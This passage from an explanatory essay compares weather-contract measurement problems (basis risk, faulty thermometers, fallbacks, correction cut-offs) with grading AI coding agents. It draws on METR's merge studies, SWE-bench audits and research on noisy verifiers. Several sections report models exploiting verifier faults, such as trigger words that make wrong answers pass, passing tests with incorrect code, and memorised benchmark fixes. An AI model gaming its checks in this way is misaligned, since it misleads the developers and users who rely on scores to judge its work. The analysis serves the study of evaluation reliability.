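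2. The principal can measure some of these results much better than others, so performance pay has to depend mainly on the measurable ones.
3. All the work draws on the same limited attention. An extra hour of test practice makes an hour on anything else more costly to the teacher.
4. The employee will do a reasonable amount of work for a fixed wage, and without a bonus has no strong reason to favour one part of the job.

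A bonus for test results moves effort towards test practice. Suppose a teacher has ten hours, and the value to the school is the hours of test practice multiplied by the hours of everything else. An even split gives 5 × 5 = 25. If a bonus shifts the split to nine hours of test practice and one of everything else, the value falls to 9, while test results improve.

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* shows that when essential work goes unmeasured, the best contract can be a fixed wage that ignores measured performance. More generally, the case for rewarding an activity weakens as performance in competing activities becomes harder to measure.

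The first two premises apply to an AI agent whose reward comes from software tests, but the third applies less well. A model does not get tired, and writing a paragraph of documentation takes it little work. Its tasks compete only when something limits the number of steps, the length of the output or the time. Without such a limit, training rewards documented and undocumented code equally if both pass the same tests. The agent would then probably neglect the untested work, but it would not necessarily shift effort from that work to the tested work.

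The fixed wage has no direct equivalent in reinforcement learning either, because a model learns nothing from a task when every attempt gets the same reward. The closest a developer can come is to leave the task out of reinforcement learning and rely on what the model has learned from human examples.

### Tests passed and work accepted

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, has twice compared automated test results with a reviewer's judgement of whether a project could accept the code.

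METR's *Research Update* (2025) used 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The people who maintain these projects had taken 1.3 hours on average to complete each task. An agent built on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet received the task descriptions but not the tests, and passed the tests in 38% of its attempts (±19 percentage points). METR's researchers reviewed 15 attempts by hand and found that none was ready to merge into the project.

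Four of those 15 had passed all the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had missing or incorrect documentation, and three had formatting or typing faults. One did not implement the core function correctly. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix each of the four, about a third of the time the original job took.

Four patches is a small sample, and the reviewers did not maintain the projects. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) improved on both points. Four active maintainers from three projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 patches by five AI models, without being told who or what had written each one. The patches covered 95 of the benchmark's 500 issues.

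The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that their projects had merged, and accepted 68% of them. METR used this figure to adjust for the strictness and inconsistency of the reviews. If maintainers accept 34% of a model's work, its adjusted score is 34 ÷ 68, or 50%. After this adjustment, acceptance averaged 24 percentage points below the automated score, down from 35, and maintainers would have rejected roughly half the patches that passed the tests.

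The gap varied from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest, so the same kind of test can serve one project's purpose much better than another's. The tests erred mostly by passing patches that maintainers would reject. In a small, non-random check of patches that had failed the tests, maintainers found a valid one for only one of 27 issues.

Neither study shows that test-based rewards caused the neglect, because METR did not compare models trained with and without them. Some of METR's results count against the idea that models put steadily less effort into untested work. Between Claude 4 Opus and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the main improvement was in code quality. METR found only weak evidence that the gap was growing, and that evidence disappeared when the analysis included only models that were the best available at their release.

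The agents also had only one attempt each, whereas a human contributor usually revises a patch after comments. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the faults. All five models date from 2025 or earlier, so the 24-point figure describes those agents under those conditions and may not hold for newer ones.

Another possible explanation is that the tests were written with human contributors in mind. A maintainer who writes tests for a colleague's patch can leave out documentation and house style, because the colleague will usually supply them or a reviewer will ask for them. An agent may not have that habit, but the tests stay the same. Similarly, the Malawian model still assumed the old type of maize after farmers had switched to another.

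### The cost of a richer criterion

One remedy is to add the missing requirements to the criterion, which is sometimes easy. Standard tools can check formatting and types with almost no effort, and would have caught one of the five kinds of fault in METR's first study. But each of the 15 patches had at least three kinds, so no single addition would have made any of them acceptable.

The other requirements are harder to measure. A coverage tool counts the lines of code that the tests run, so a test that runs every line and checks nothing scores 100%. Judging documentation takes a person or another model, and someone has to check that judge. Every added measure needs its own definition, version and threshold, and adds errors of its own. If five independent checks each reject 5% of good work, together they reject 23% of it.

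Each added index also tends to help less than the one before. Suppose the first index has a correlation of 0.8 with the loss, which leaves 36% of the variance in the loss unexplained. Adding a second index that has a correlation of 0.3 with the loss and none with the first index lowers this to 27%. If the two indices overlap, as quality measures usually do, the second typically adds less.

Woodard and Garcia used only one contract per season, partly because they had just 35 years of data and using several contracts would have increased the risk of fitting their hedge to chance patterns. A developer who adjusts the weights of ten quality scores to match a few dozen maintainers' decisions takes the same risk.

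Malawi's insurer had already added crops, population and costs to a rainfall measure to bring it closer to the insurance's purpose. The crop component caused the failure because it was based on the wrong type of maize. A plain rainfall index would have avoided that error, although it might have missed the drought's effects in other ways.

At the other extreme, Jamaica's bond depends only on a storm's path and how low its pressure falls, and takes no account of flooding. Plenum told Fortune it liked this kind of trigger because it minimises uncertainty after the event.

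An extra measure is worth adding when it catches a common failure and is easy to check. Otherwise, the principal may do better to accept the gap between the measurement and its purpose and plan for it.

### Pricing the gap and keeping other cover

Hedgers usually decide how much basis risk is worth paying to remove. A company can negotiate a private contract based on its local weather station, but Guo, Sun and van Kooten point out in *Risking-sharing Efficiency of Hedging Strategies* that the other party might then default. Alternatively, the company can keep the exchange contract and add a second one on the difference between the local temperature and the one used in the exchange contract. *The Effectiveness of Using a Basis Hedging Strategy* found that this worked significantly better in winter than in summer.

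A closer fit can be expensive. George Richardson of the World Bank told Fortune that a bond that pays out more often will cost more in premiums. According to the World Bank's *Third Catastrophe Bond for Jamaica* (2026), the $200 million replacement bond has a 3.86% modelled chance of paying out in any year, compared with 2.34% for the 2024 bond. A different firm modelled the risk, which may explain part of the change. Investors earn a margin of 6.75%, or $13.5 million a year, for bearing an expected loss of about $5 million.

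Jamaica also has sources of disaster funding that do not depend on the bond's trigger: reserve funds for small disasters, credit lines for larger ones, and a policy with a regional insurer that uses its own loss model. After Beryl, that insurer paid $26.9 million, and Jamaica could have drawn another $207 million in credit. Meenan estimates the government's costs at $85 million to $200 million, so the country could cover them without the bond. After Melissa, the regional insurer paid nearly $92 million, according to the World Bank's *Jamaica Preparedness Delivers After Devastating Hurricane* (2025), on top of the bond's $150 million.

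Malawi's policy had no such protection against errors in its index. Reeves argues that schemes of this kind need a basis risk fund, which pays when the index clearly misses a real disaster, and a procedure for deciding when that has happened. A commercial insurer might object that this would bring back the loss inspections the index was supposed to avoid.

Someone who employs an AI agent can use both methods. METR's first study gives a rough estimate of the gap. The original jobs took 78 minutes on average, and a patch that passed the tests needed another 26 minutes of human work, so it saved at most 52 minutes, or two-thirds of the job, before counting review time. On these figures, a firm that pays the full rate for every passing patch is overpaying. It could hold back a third of the payment until a maintainer merges the code.

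Just as Jamaica keeps reserves, a principal can set aside some maintainers' hours to review a random sample of passing work and repair the problems they find. In training, the developer should keep some of these reviews out of the reward. Once a review contributes to the reward, it becomes part of the index, and the developer needs other evidence to tell whether the score still reflects the purpose.

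## Random error, systematic error and how each is corrected

Besides basis risk, a weather contract is exposed to thermometer errors. Their cost depends on their size and, even more, on whether they repeat in the same direction.

### Two errors over one winter

Take a contract on heating degree days from 1 November to 31 March, a period of 151 days. Suppose that each day's recorded average misses the true one by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.5°F, and that one day's error has no bearing on the next. Some days read too warm and others too cold, so most of the error cancels. The standard deviation of the total grows only with the square root of the number of days:

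0.5 × √151 ≈ 6 HDD

Now suppose the sensor always reads 1°F too cold. Every winter day adds one HDD too many, and nothing cancels:

1 × 151 = 151 HDD

The second error is twice as large as the first on a typical day but about 25 times as large over the season. At CME's $20 a point, the first error is worth about $120 and the second about $3,020. At $5,000 a point, as in the old private option described earlier, they are worth about $31,000 and $755,000.

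Even random errors cancel only if high and low errors of the same size change the index by equal amounts. HDD cannot fall below zero, so on a day whose true average is exactly 65°F, a reading that is too cold adds to the index, but one that is too warm doesn't reduce it. With random errors of 0.5°F, such a day adds 0.2 HDD on average instead of zero. This makes no difference in a Chicago January, but it biases the index slightly upward in a mild month.

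Systematic errors can last for months. Hugh Johnson, formerly of the National Weather Service, writes in *Albany airport needs more accurate thermometer* (The Altamont Enterprise, 2021) that the airport's sensor was found in July 2020 to be reading a degree too warm. Its replacement read about three degrees too cold, and the next one, installed that October, was still at least two degrees too cold a year later. A meteorologist at the Weather Service's Albany office confirmed to the newspaper that the thermometer was several degrees off. An error of two degrees would have added about 300 HDD to the winter of 2020–21, and a contract that settled on the published figures would have counted all of them in its payout.

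Johnson noticed the error by comparing the airport's temperatures with those in Pittsfield and Glens Falls. Both places are usually about three degrees colder than the airport, but their monthly averages had become very close to the airport's.

### Changes at the station

Sellers estimate a fair price from decades of a station's readings, but the contract settles on the current instrument. If the station used to measure differently, the older readings can mislead traders even when the current sensor is accurate.

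Mark Gibbas of Applied Insurance Research, a modelling company, gives an example in *Boston-based Air updates weather data*. A station has 25 years of records, but its sensors were moved five years ago. If the new spot is 1°F cooler, the 25-year average is 0.8°F warmer than the conditions the sensors now measure. Over 151 winter days, the raw record understates the expected index by about 121 HDD, or $604,000 at $5,000 per HDD. A buyer who knew about the move could expect to profit from a seller who did not, even in ordinary weather.

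Speedwell gives similar figures for four stations, where uncorrected station changes shift the expected index by 133 to 190 HDD, or $665,000 to $950,000 at the same rate.

The remedy is to adjust the old readings to match the current instrument. Insurance Journal (2003) describes a service called Climetrix that used statistical tests and each station's history to look for such breaks in the records of the most commonly traded stations. According to the National Weather Service's *2018 ASOS* (2018), the agency and the national climate archive record the dates when automated stations replaced human observers.

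An analyst can measure the break by subtracting the average reading of several neighbouring stations from the station's own reading each day. A cold front lowers both figures, so the difference barely changes, whereas moving the sensor causes a lasting shift in the difference. The analyst then adds or subtracts the size of that shift throughout the older record.

This adjustment has its own error. Suppose the daily differences scatter by 2°F, and the analyst compares 100 days before the move with 100 days after it. If the days are independent, the standard error of the step is 2 × √(1/100 + 1/100), or 0.28°F. Because the same adjustment applies to every old reading, this error doesn't cancel, and it amounts to about 43 HDD per winter. An analyst who adjusts for a step of 0.2°F on this evidence may easily make the record worse.

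### Cleaning the daily readings

Settlement agents also look for errors in each day's new data. Speedwell Weather, in a presentation for clients, says that it checks more than 5,000 sites every day and draws on a database of over 100,000 for comparison. The University of Sheffield's *Weather market data supplier* describes the routine at a firm in this business, where the work starts at 7.30 each morning. Between them, the two accounts give roughly this sequence:

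1. Software looks for impossible values and for contradictions within the station's own record. A daily high below one of that day's hourly readings is suspect, and so is a long spell of sunshine under full cloud.
2. The software estimates what the station should have reported from its neighbours. In the Sheffield example, Heathrow reports a high of 25°C while Northolt and a couple of other nearby stations report 20°C, so the firm investigates.
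3. Staff compare the reading with other evidence. Hourly data can show whether the temperature climbed to its peak or jumped there for a single observation. Radar can show rain over a gauge that recorded none, and satellite images can show cloud over a station that reported sunshine.
4. A meteorologist decides whether the reading is an error or unusual weather.
5. If it is clearly an error, the firm substitutes an estimate, often from hourly data or neighbouring stations, and asks the national weather service for a correction. It keeps the original reading beside the new one, with a note explaining the change.

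Speedwell requires a second senior staff member to approve any change to settlement data. It uses much the same methods to fill in days with no reading.

Checking each day's reading separately is a poor way to find a small, lasting error. Suppose the estimate from neighbouring stations typically misses an accurate reading by 2°F, and the software flags any reading more than 5°F from the estimate. It would flag about 1.2% of accurate readings, or roughly 60 a day across 5,000 sites. If one sensor began to read 1°F too cold, the software would flag it on about 2.4% of days, which nobody would notice. Averaging the gap between reading and estimate works much better, because after 64 days the standard error of the average is 0.25°F, and a lasting error of 1°F is easy to detect.

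Staff must judge which neighbouring stations to use, how large a gap is suspicious and what the replacement value should be. Speedwell's rule is to "do no harm", which means changing a reading only on evidence. Replacing every surprising value with the local average would remove real extremes along with errors, such as a hard frost in one valley, and the data would then understate the conditions that many contracts are meant to cover. Speedwell keeps people in the process partly because automated checks often fail in extreme weather.

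Speedwell also argues that no contract can prescribe a method for every case. It has an interest in saying so, since it sells the alternative. Two competent meteorologists might well choose different replacement values for the same day. Speedwell's main protection against bias is that it usually asks not to know the strike, the index level at which payment begins, so the person changing a reading is less likely to know which side will benefit.

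### A verifier's error rates

A verifier can also be wrong at random or in a consistent direction. Suppose it passes a share *a* of an agent's failures (the false-positive rate) and rejects a share *b* of its successes (the false-negative rate). If the agent truly succeeds at a share *s* of its tasks, it earns passes from the successes that the verifier accepts and the failures that it misses:

expected score = s(1 − b) + (1 − s)a = a + (1 − a − b)s

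Solving for *s* gives the correction:

s = (score − a) ÷ (1 − a − b)

With a = 5% and b = 10%, an agent that scores 56% has a true success rate of (56 − 5) ÷ 0.85, or 60%.

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier error, reports error rates for two verifiers on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. A rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and passed no wrong ones. A language model acting as judge rejected 16.2% of correct answers and passed 33.6% of wrong ones. By the formula, a model that truly solves 80% of the problems would score 72% with the first verifier and 74% with the second. A model that solves 40% would score 36% and 54%, a gap of 18 points instead of 2.

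The correction removes the systematic error but magnifies the random error. Dividing by 0.85 makes the score's standard error 18% larger, and if both error rates were 30%, the correction would multiply it by 2.5. Someone also has to measure *a* and *b*, usually by having people regrade a sample. If the verifier passes 5 out of 100 known failures, the estimate of *a* has a standard error of about two points. A mistake in this estimate affects every score the developer corrects with it, as does an error in the size of a station's step for the readings it is used to adjust.

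Voting among several verifiers helps only to the extent that they make different mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading judge models together provided about as much information as two independent votes. Similarly, averaging the readings of nine thermometers with the same faulty design would not remove the error they share.

Many developers care only about which agent is better. If the verifier has the same error rates, a and b, for both agents, the difference between their expected scores is (1 − a − b) times the true difference. The better agent therefore has the higher expected score if a + b is below 1. At exactly 1 the expected scores are equal, and above 1 the worse agent has the higher expected score.

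Equal error rates are the harder condition to meet. In this example, a + b is well below 1 for both agents, yet the weaker one scores higher:

| | Agent X | Agent Y |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 60% | 50% |
| Failures that pass | 5% | 30% |
| Successes rejected | 10% | 10% |
| Expected score | 56% | 60% |

Both sides of a weather contract settle on the same thermometer reading, but a verifier's accuracy can depend on which agent it is grading. One agent might, for instance, write incorrect code that passes every test.

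### Faulty tests in SWE-bench

SWE-bench Verified, the checked set of 500 software repair tasks, has both kinds of error. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests were too narrow and required a particular way of writing the fix. In 18.8%, they were too wide and checked for functions that the task description never mentioned. The remaining 5.1% had other problems.

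One narrow test imports a function called get_annotation, a name that isn't in the task description, so a correct fix that uses another name crashes the test. One wide test comes from a developer's patch that fixed three bugs. The task describes only the third bug, and models often fix it correctly but fail the tests for the other two.

The auditors chose tasks that o3 found difficult, so the share of faulty tasks in the whole benchmark is lower than 59.4%. But even if the other 362 tasks were perfect, the 82 faulty ones would make up 16% of the total.

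Some models passed these tests anyway. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In its written reasoning for one task, it recalled release notes for Django, a web framework, that mention a parameter the tests required but the task description left out. Every leading model OpenAI examined could reproduce some of the original fixes or task descriptions from memory. A model that has seen the fix during training therefore has a lower false-negative rate than an equally capable one that hasn't, which breaks the condition for a fair ranking. OpenAI stopped reporting its scores on the benchmark.

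The false positives come from behaviour that no test covers. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) explains that the benchmark runs only the test files that the original developers changed along with their fix, so a patch can break other behaviour and still pass. *SWE-ABS* (2026) strengthens the tests in two stages. The first finds code that the fix affects but no test reaches, and adds tests for it. The second generates plausible but wrong patches that pass the existing tests, and writes new tests to reject them.

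*Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) reports that the stronger tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had passed the old ones. These patches came from the benchmark's top 30 submissions, and *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) reports that all 30 changed rank.

About 20% of passing patches are wrong, but this isn't the false-positive rate *a*, which is the share of failures that the tests pass. Suppose an agent passes 375 of the 500 tasks and 20% of those passes are wrong. It has correctly solved 300 tasks and failed 200, assuming the tests rejected no correct patches. The old tests passed 75 of those 200 failures, so *a* is 37.5%. The two figures differ more for better agents, because they have fewer failures for the wrong passes to come from.

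Stronger tests can reduce false positives but increase false negatives. Before the main evaluation, the SWE-ABS researchers inspected their new tests and found that 53 of the 500 tasks had some that were tied to details of the original developers' fix. They revised or removed those tests. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* recommends judging any such improvement by the correct patches it keeps as well as the wrong ones it catches.

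Replacing the benchmark did not solve the problem either. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a harder set with 731 public tasks, then audited it too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes a procedure much like a settlement agent's. An automated filter flagged 286 suspect tasks, AI agents investigated them, and five engineers independently reviewed each one. The agents and a supervising researcher judged 200 tasks broken, while the engineers judged 249 broken. The engineers also found more than twice as many tasks whose tests were too weak. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken and withdrew its recommendation.

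### How repeated attempts find rare errors

A false-positive rate of 1% sounds low, and for a weather contract that settles once, a 1% chance of error stays at 1%. An agent in training may attempt the same kind of task hundreds of times. If it makes 300 wrong attempts and each has an independent 1% chance of passing, the probability that at least one passes is:

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

On average, three will pass. Suppose that in one of the eight-attempt training rounds described earlier, every attempt is wrong but one passes by mistake. Only that attempt has an above-average reward, so all the model learns from the round is to repeat a wrong answer.

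False passes matter most on hard tasks. If an agent truly succeeds half the time, a 1% false-positive rate means 99% of its passes are genuine. If it succeeds once in 200 attempts, about two-thirds of its passes are false at the same rate.

If a verifier passes a wrong answer at random, perhaps because a server returned the wrong result, the same answer will fail 99 times out of 100 when the model tries it again. Later rounds of training will then undo most of the error's effect. A verifier with a consistent fault passes the same wrong answer every time, so training makes that answer more common. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) proposes searching for a verifier's false positives before training begins.

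Deliberate searching finds more wrong patches that pass a task's tests. In a study that Gupta and Joshi cite, an automated attacker searched for such patches for tasks in SWE-bench Verified. It found one for 18.4% of sampled tasks with a single attempt, and for 28.5% when it could keep trying.

Users who never train a model can run into the same effect. Someone who reruns an agent until its code passes a check will stop at the first pass, whether or not the code is correct, so even random errors in the check do harm here.

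### Training with an unreliable verifier

Since 2025, researchers have measured how much verifier error training can tolerate. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analysed training in which the algorithm also divides by the spread of the rewards. If *p* is the probability that the model gives a wrong answer, it changes at a rate proportional to:

−(1 − a − b) × p²(1 − p)² ÷ σ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything except 1 − a − b is positive, so the sign of that term alone determines the direction. If a + b is below 1, wrong answers die out. If it equals 1, the model drifts, and if it is above 1, wrong answers take over.

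Rad and colleagues conclude that random errors affect how fast a model learns but not where it ends up, as long as a + b stays below 1. They trained a small model to write Python code with artificial errors in the verdicts. As predicted, it improved when a + b was below 1 and got worse when a + b was above 1. But real training stops at some point, and a model that learns more slowly is worse when it does. In results that Gupta and Joshi tabulate from the same study, the model scored 20.8 with clean verdicts. When 1 − a − b was 0.3, it scored 16.0 if most of the errors were false negatives and 14.6 if most were false positives.

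Other experiments that Gupta and Joshi survey show that models can tolerate many wrong verdicts, but not always. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, rose from 5% to 72% on MATH-500 when researchers reversed the verdicts on 40% of the questions, compared with 76% when the verdicts were correct. Llama-3.1-8B, a model of similar size, collapsed when they reversed only 30%, although the formula predicts only slower learning.

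Consistent errors can do far more damage if the model can trigger them. In one controlled experiment on arithmetic, a model trained with a verifier that passed any answer containing the word "python" had an accuracy of 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct verifier. When the verifier instead passed answers that opened with "Certainly", accuracy stalled at 64.3%. A trigger that worked only half the time had no such effect, because the model gained too little from using it.

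Some consistent errors give the model nothing to exploit. In another study, weak programming tests passed some wrong answers, which raised the training reward but left accuracy on new problems unchanged. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the harm depends mainly on whether the model can find and reproduce the error. But their evidence is narrow, because 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family, and most of the tasks were mathematical.

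Developers can build the correction for *a* and *b* into the training algorithm. One version needs only the false-negative rate, which it estimates by sending about a tenth of the rejected answers to a second verifier. In a test where a checker rejected correct answers because of their format, this version raised the final score from 20.4 to 31.2. With real verifiers, the gain was only 1.2 to 2.8 points. The same correction failed when the answer key contained the model's own typical mistakes, even though the researchers supplied the true error rates, and the only remedy that worked was rechecking the key.

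The error rates can also change as the model improves. In one study, a verifier that worked without an answer key passed 32% of wrong answers from weak models and 83% from strong ones, presumably because the strong models' mistakes were more convincing. The study did not measure change during training, but it gives reason to doubt that an estimate of *a* from an early version of a model still holds for later versions. Gupta and Joshi advise measuring both rates on the model's own answers at the start and end of training, just as one would check a weather station's history against its current sensor.

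### One run or sixteen

An agent's own failures can also be random or consistent, and a single run does not show which. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as counting how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants, and each model answered every question six times.

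The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. Kelly and colleagues also estimated how often a model would get a whole family right in all 16 runs, four on each variant. Even if a model answers a question correctly in five runs out of six, the chance that four runs drawn from those six are all correct is only one in three. The top five models averaged 86% on this stricter measure.

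If each run failed independently 3% of the time, a model would succeed in all 16 runs only 61% of the time (0.97¹⁶). The actual figure is much higher because the failures are concentrated in a few questions. Across all 18 models, about half the shortfall came from questions a model got wrong in every run, and half from questions it got wrong in only some runs.

Retrying can fix only random errors. With four tries at each question, the top five models answered 97% to 98% of the questions correctly at least once, hardly more than with one try. The researchers had picked questions that at least one model had failed, so these figures don't measure how often the models fail at everyday work.

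Requiring 16 correct runs also gives the verifier 16 chances to reject a correct answer. Kelly and colleagues used one language model to judge answers and a second to review the failures. According to the second model, about 3% of the failures might have been acceptable, or roughly 0.3% of all runs. If such errors were independent and equally common for every model, they would wrongly fail nearly 5% of families. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, failed 7.6%. The true effect is probably smaller, because the doubtful verdicts are likely to cluster on the same few questions and the best model had fewer failures to misjudge. But a principal who writes "must succeed every time" into a criterion needs a verifier with a much lower false-negative rate than a single run would require.

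## Missing and revised measurements

A power cut or a broken sensor can stop a weather station from recording a reading, but the parties must still settle the contract. Contracts therefore include fallbacks, which are substitute measurements or procedures that the parties agree on in advance. The weather service may also revise a reading after publishing it, perhaps after payment has been made. To deal with this, contracts set a finality cut-off, after which corrections no longer affect the outcome.

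### The order of fallbacks

The commodity definitions published by ISDA (2005), which private weather contracts can adopt by reference, contain six fallbacks. Unless the parties choose otherwise, they apply in this order until one of them produces a figure:

1. Another data provider's figure for the same station.
2. Synoptic data, meaning readings from the same station that have not been through the final quality control.
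3. The reading at a fallback station, adjusted for the usual difference between the two places.
4. The reading at a second fallback station, adjusted in the same way.
5. A figure that the parties negotiate in good faith, at the latest by the third business day after the date set for calculating the payment.
6. Termination of the contract without fault on either side.

The first four fallbacks apply only if the parties named a provider or station, or chose to allow synoptic data, when they made the contract. If they left those parts of the contract blank, they go straight to negotiation when a reading is missing.

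The order keeps the substitute as close as possible to the original measurement, because an unchecked reading from the right thermometer is usually a better guide than a checked one from another town. Some parties, however, distrust synoptic data and prefer a separate station, according to lawyers writing in GlobalCapital, who also list fallbacks among the most disputed terms.

Negotiation is a weak fallback because every extra degree day moves money from one party to the other, and by then each party knows which number would benefit it. Termination is drastic because one missing day out of 151 can end the whole contract. A payment can still be due after termination. Both parties count as equally affected, and the master agreement governs how to value their losses. GlobalCapital describes a common method, which averages what the contract would have paid in each of the past ten years and multiplies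 the result by an agreed factor. A contract that would have paid $100,000 in four of those years and nothing in the other six is worth $40,000 before the factor, even if the winter just ended was the coldest of all.

### One missing day

Suppose a private HDD contract pays $5,000 a point and settles on station A. On 14 January, A reports a low of 24°F but no high, and the high isn't available from another provider or the raw data. The fallback station, B, reports a high of 41°F.

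ISDA's adjustment uses the ten nearest earlier days and the ten nearest later days on which both stations reported a high. Suppose that A's highs over those 20 days were lower than B's by 68 degrees in total. The average difference is:

−68 ÷ 20 = −3.4°F

The estimated high at A is therefore 41 − 3.4 = 37.6°F. Under the definitions, this is rounded to the accuracy of the original data, which gives 38°F. The day's average is (38 + 24) ÷ 2 = 31°F, which gives 34 HDD. Using B's unadjusted high would have given 32.5 HDD and cost the buyer $7,500.

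The adjustment removes the usual difference between the stations, but not any departure from it on 14 January. If the daily difference typically varies from its average by 2°F, the estimated high will typically be off by slightly more than 2°F, which moves the index by about one HDD, or $5,000.

Filling the gap with station A's average for the month would be simpler but less reliable, because stations are probably more likely to fail in bad weather. If an ice storm cuts the power on the coldest day in January, the monthly average leaves out the cold that the buyer paid to be covered against, while station B's reading for that day still reflects it.

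The method uses readings from no more than 25 days either side of a missing day, so an outage of 51 days or more leaves at least one day with nothing to compare. A second fallback station does not help, because its adjustment also needs readings from A. Filling in a missing day at the end of the contract requires ten days of later readings, so the parties should not set the calculation date too early.

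The parties to a contract that counts rainy days can choose not to apply the adjustment. If B's daily rainfall is usually 2 mm more than A's, subtracting 2 mm from B's reading on a dry day would give A a negative rainfall figure.

### Published but not final

The parties can also require "final edited data". A day then counts as missing until the data provider has published its fully checked figure, even if an earlier version is already on the provider's website. Otherwise, a day is missing only when the provider has published nothing. FpML's *WeatherIndexData*, part of a standard format for recording derivatives electronically, requires this yes-or-no choice in every record, while the list of fallbacks is optional.

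Requiring final edited data can produce odd results when the fallbacks apply. Under that requirement, an unchecked reading from the named station counts as missing. If the parties allow synoptic data, that same reading is used as synoptic data and determines the payment, unless another provider has a figure. If they rule out synoptic data, the contract may settle on data from a town thirty miles away even though the named station has published a reading.

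A contract also needs to define "final." Under the National Weather Service's *Climate Records* (2025), an instruction to its forecast offices, all data are preliminary until the national climate archive has completed its quality control. Each office posts a table of daily figures by the third day of the following month and marks it as the final posting, but under the instruction this label does not make the data final. A contract that calls only for "the final figure" could mean either the office's posted figure or the archive's quality-controlled one.

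Forecast offices do not estimate missing temperatures. An office may use a backup site if it is nearby with similar exposure, the archive accepts its data, its instruments meet the agency's standards and the station's file records the arrangement. Otherwise the office prints "MM" for missing, and one missing day leaves the preliminary total for the month blank. Basing a contract on the sum of the daily figures, rather than on the published monthly total, limits the loss to the missing day instead of the whole month.

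Software compiles the daily climate report from an automatic summary sent by the station. When the summary has gaps, the office may fill them from the hourly METARs, which can miss the day's peak. A contract that names the daily report therefore also relies on this fallback, usually without mentioning it.

An office corrects the archive by filing a ticket in a system called Datzilla, stating the day and the change. Corrections can arrive very late. In May 2021, the archive released its climate averages for 1991 to 2020. Over the next year, forecast offices queried the averages for 60 stations, and the archive changed its figures for 23 of them. For 21 of these, the Weather Service had supplied additional or corrected data. For the other two, the archive withdrew some averages as inaccurate because nobody could repair the data behind them.

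### Three cut-offs

No waiting period catches every correction, so each market has chosen a different point at which to stop.

| | Kalshi, daily high | CME, monthly index | Private contract with two-stage data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Daily climate report | Speedwell's index | Speedwell's initial data, then its final data |
| Time for corrections after the last day | Hours, if the report is punctual | Until the second business day | An agreed interval, such as 30 days |
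| Corrections after the first payment | Ignored | No second settlement in the contract's rules | Can lead to a second payment |

The Weather Service issues its report on the previous day between 12:30 and 5:00 a.m. local time, and Kalshi's New York contract expires at 7:00 or 8:00 a.m. That leaves 2 to 7.5 hours for a correction. Kalshi's terms say that revisions before expiry "may be taken into account", so a correction made in time might still not count. The terms also set no value for a missing measurement, which the report marks "MM". If the report showed "MM" for a week, Kalshi would have to use its power to name a new source, which it can do even after trading has begun.

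CME (2021) effectively leaves readings from early in the month open to correction for longer than later ones. In its example, the December 1998 contract settled on 5 January 1999. By then the reading for 1 December had been open to correction for 35 days and the reading for 31 December for five. The rule also applies the index method "in effect on that date", so a change of method in mid-December would have affected contracts that traders already held.

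In the private market, Speedwell Weather delivers its initial and final settlement data as separate series. After the agreed interval, it rechecks every value using any new information.

Waiting longer before settling lowers the chance of using a value that the weather service later corrects, but each extra week helps less than the one before. Suppose 4% of readings will eventually change, and half of the outstanding corrections arrive each week. The chance of settling on a value that later changes falls from 4% to 2% after one week, 1% after two and 0.25% after four. Each week of delay still costs the recipient of a $200,000 payment about $300 in interest at 8% a year, and far more if the company needs the money to pay for fuel. Even a month's wait would not have helped with the Albany airport thermometer's error, which lasted a year.

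### A second payment

Some contracts avoid the choice by paying early and correcting the payment later. GlobalCapital gives the example of the Japan Meteorological Agency, which at the time published data a month after recording them, so the data could arrive after the payment date.

Under ISDA's "data correction" option, the parties choose a correction period, counted in days from the end of the contract. If the data provider publishes or changes a reading within that period, the calculation agent recalculates the payment, and the difference is due within two business days of the agent's notice. If a reading is still missing when the correction period ends, the fallbacks apply again.

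The same option covers readings that a fallback had replaced. If the real high for 14 January is found three weeks later to be 36°F, the day's average becomes 30°F and the day counts for 35 HDD instead of 34. A seller that has already paid based on 34 HDD owes another $5,000.

A second payment may require the company that received the money to return some of it, and whichever side is owed the difference bears the risk that the other can no longer pay. Two firms with a master agreement are at least still in contact, but on an exchange, the clearing house would have to recover money from traders who have since closed their accounts.

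Corrections can also leave a hedged party exposed if its contracts have different cut-offs for revised data. A bank might sell a utility a private contract that allows for data corrections and offset it with CME futures on the same station. If a later correction adds 10 HDD to the index, the bank owes the utility for 10 more points but receives nothing further on its futures. The bank would have been safer if both contracts had used the same cut-off, even if both then settled on a wrong value.

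### Why a false value can stay final

Once everyone knows that the recorded high was wrong, refusing to correct the payment looks unfair. There are good reasons to refuse anyway.

Both parties knew about the cut-off when they agreed the price. If errors are equally likely to help either side, neither overpaid by accepting them, and the errors tend to balance over many contracts. The cut-off also lets the utility pay its suppliers and the bank close its books without holding money back in case an old reading changes. Without it, the losing side of every large contract would have a reason to keep searching old station records for a mistake whose correction would favour it.

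The argument is weaker when errors consistently favour one side, and it fails when one side can cause them. It also applies only to the payment. The weather service should still correct its record, because sellers use it to price next year's contracts.

### Agent runs that nobody graded

Evaluations of AI agents can have missing measurements too. The grading program may crash, the agent may run out of time, or the website in the task may be offline. A missing temperature appears as a blank or "MM", but evaluation software often stores a missing grade as zero, which looks the same as a failure.

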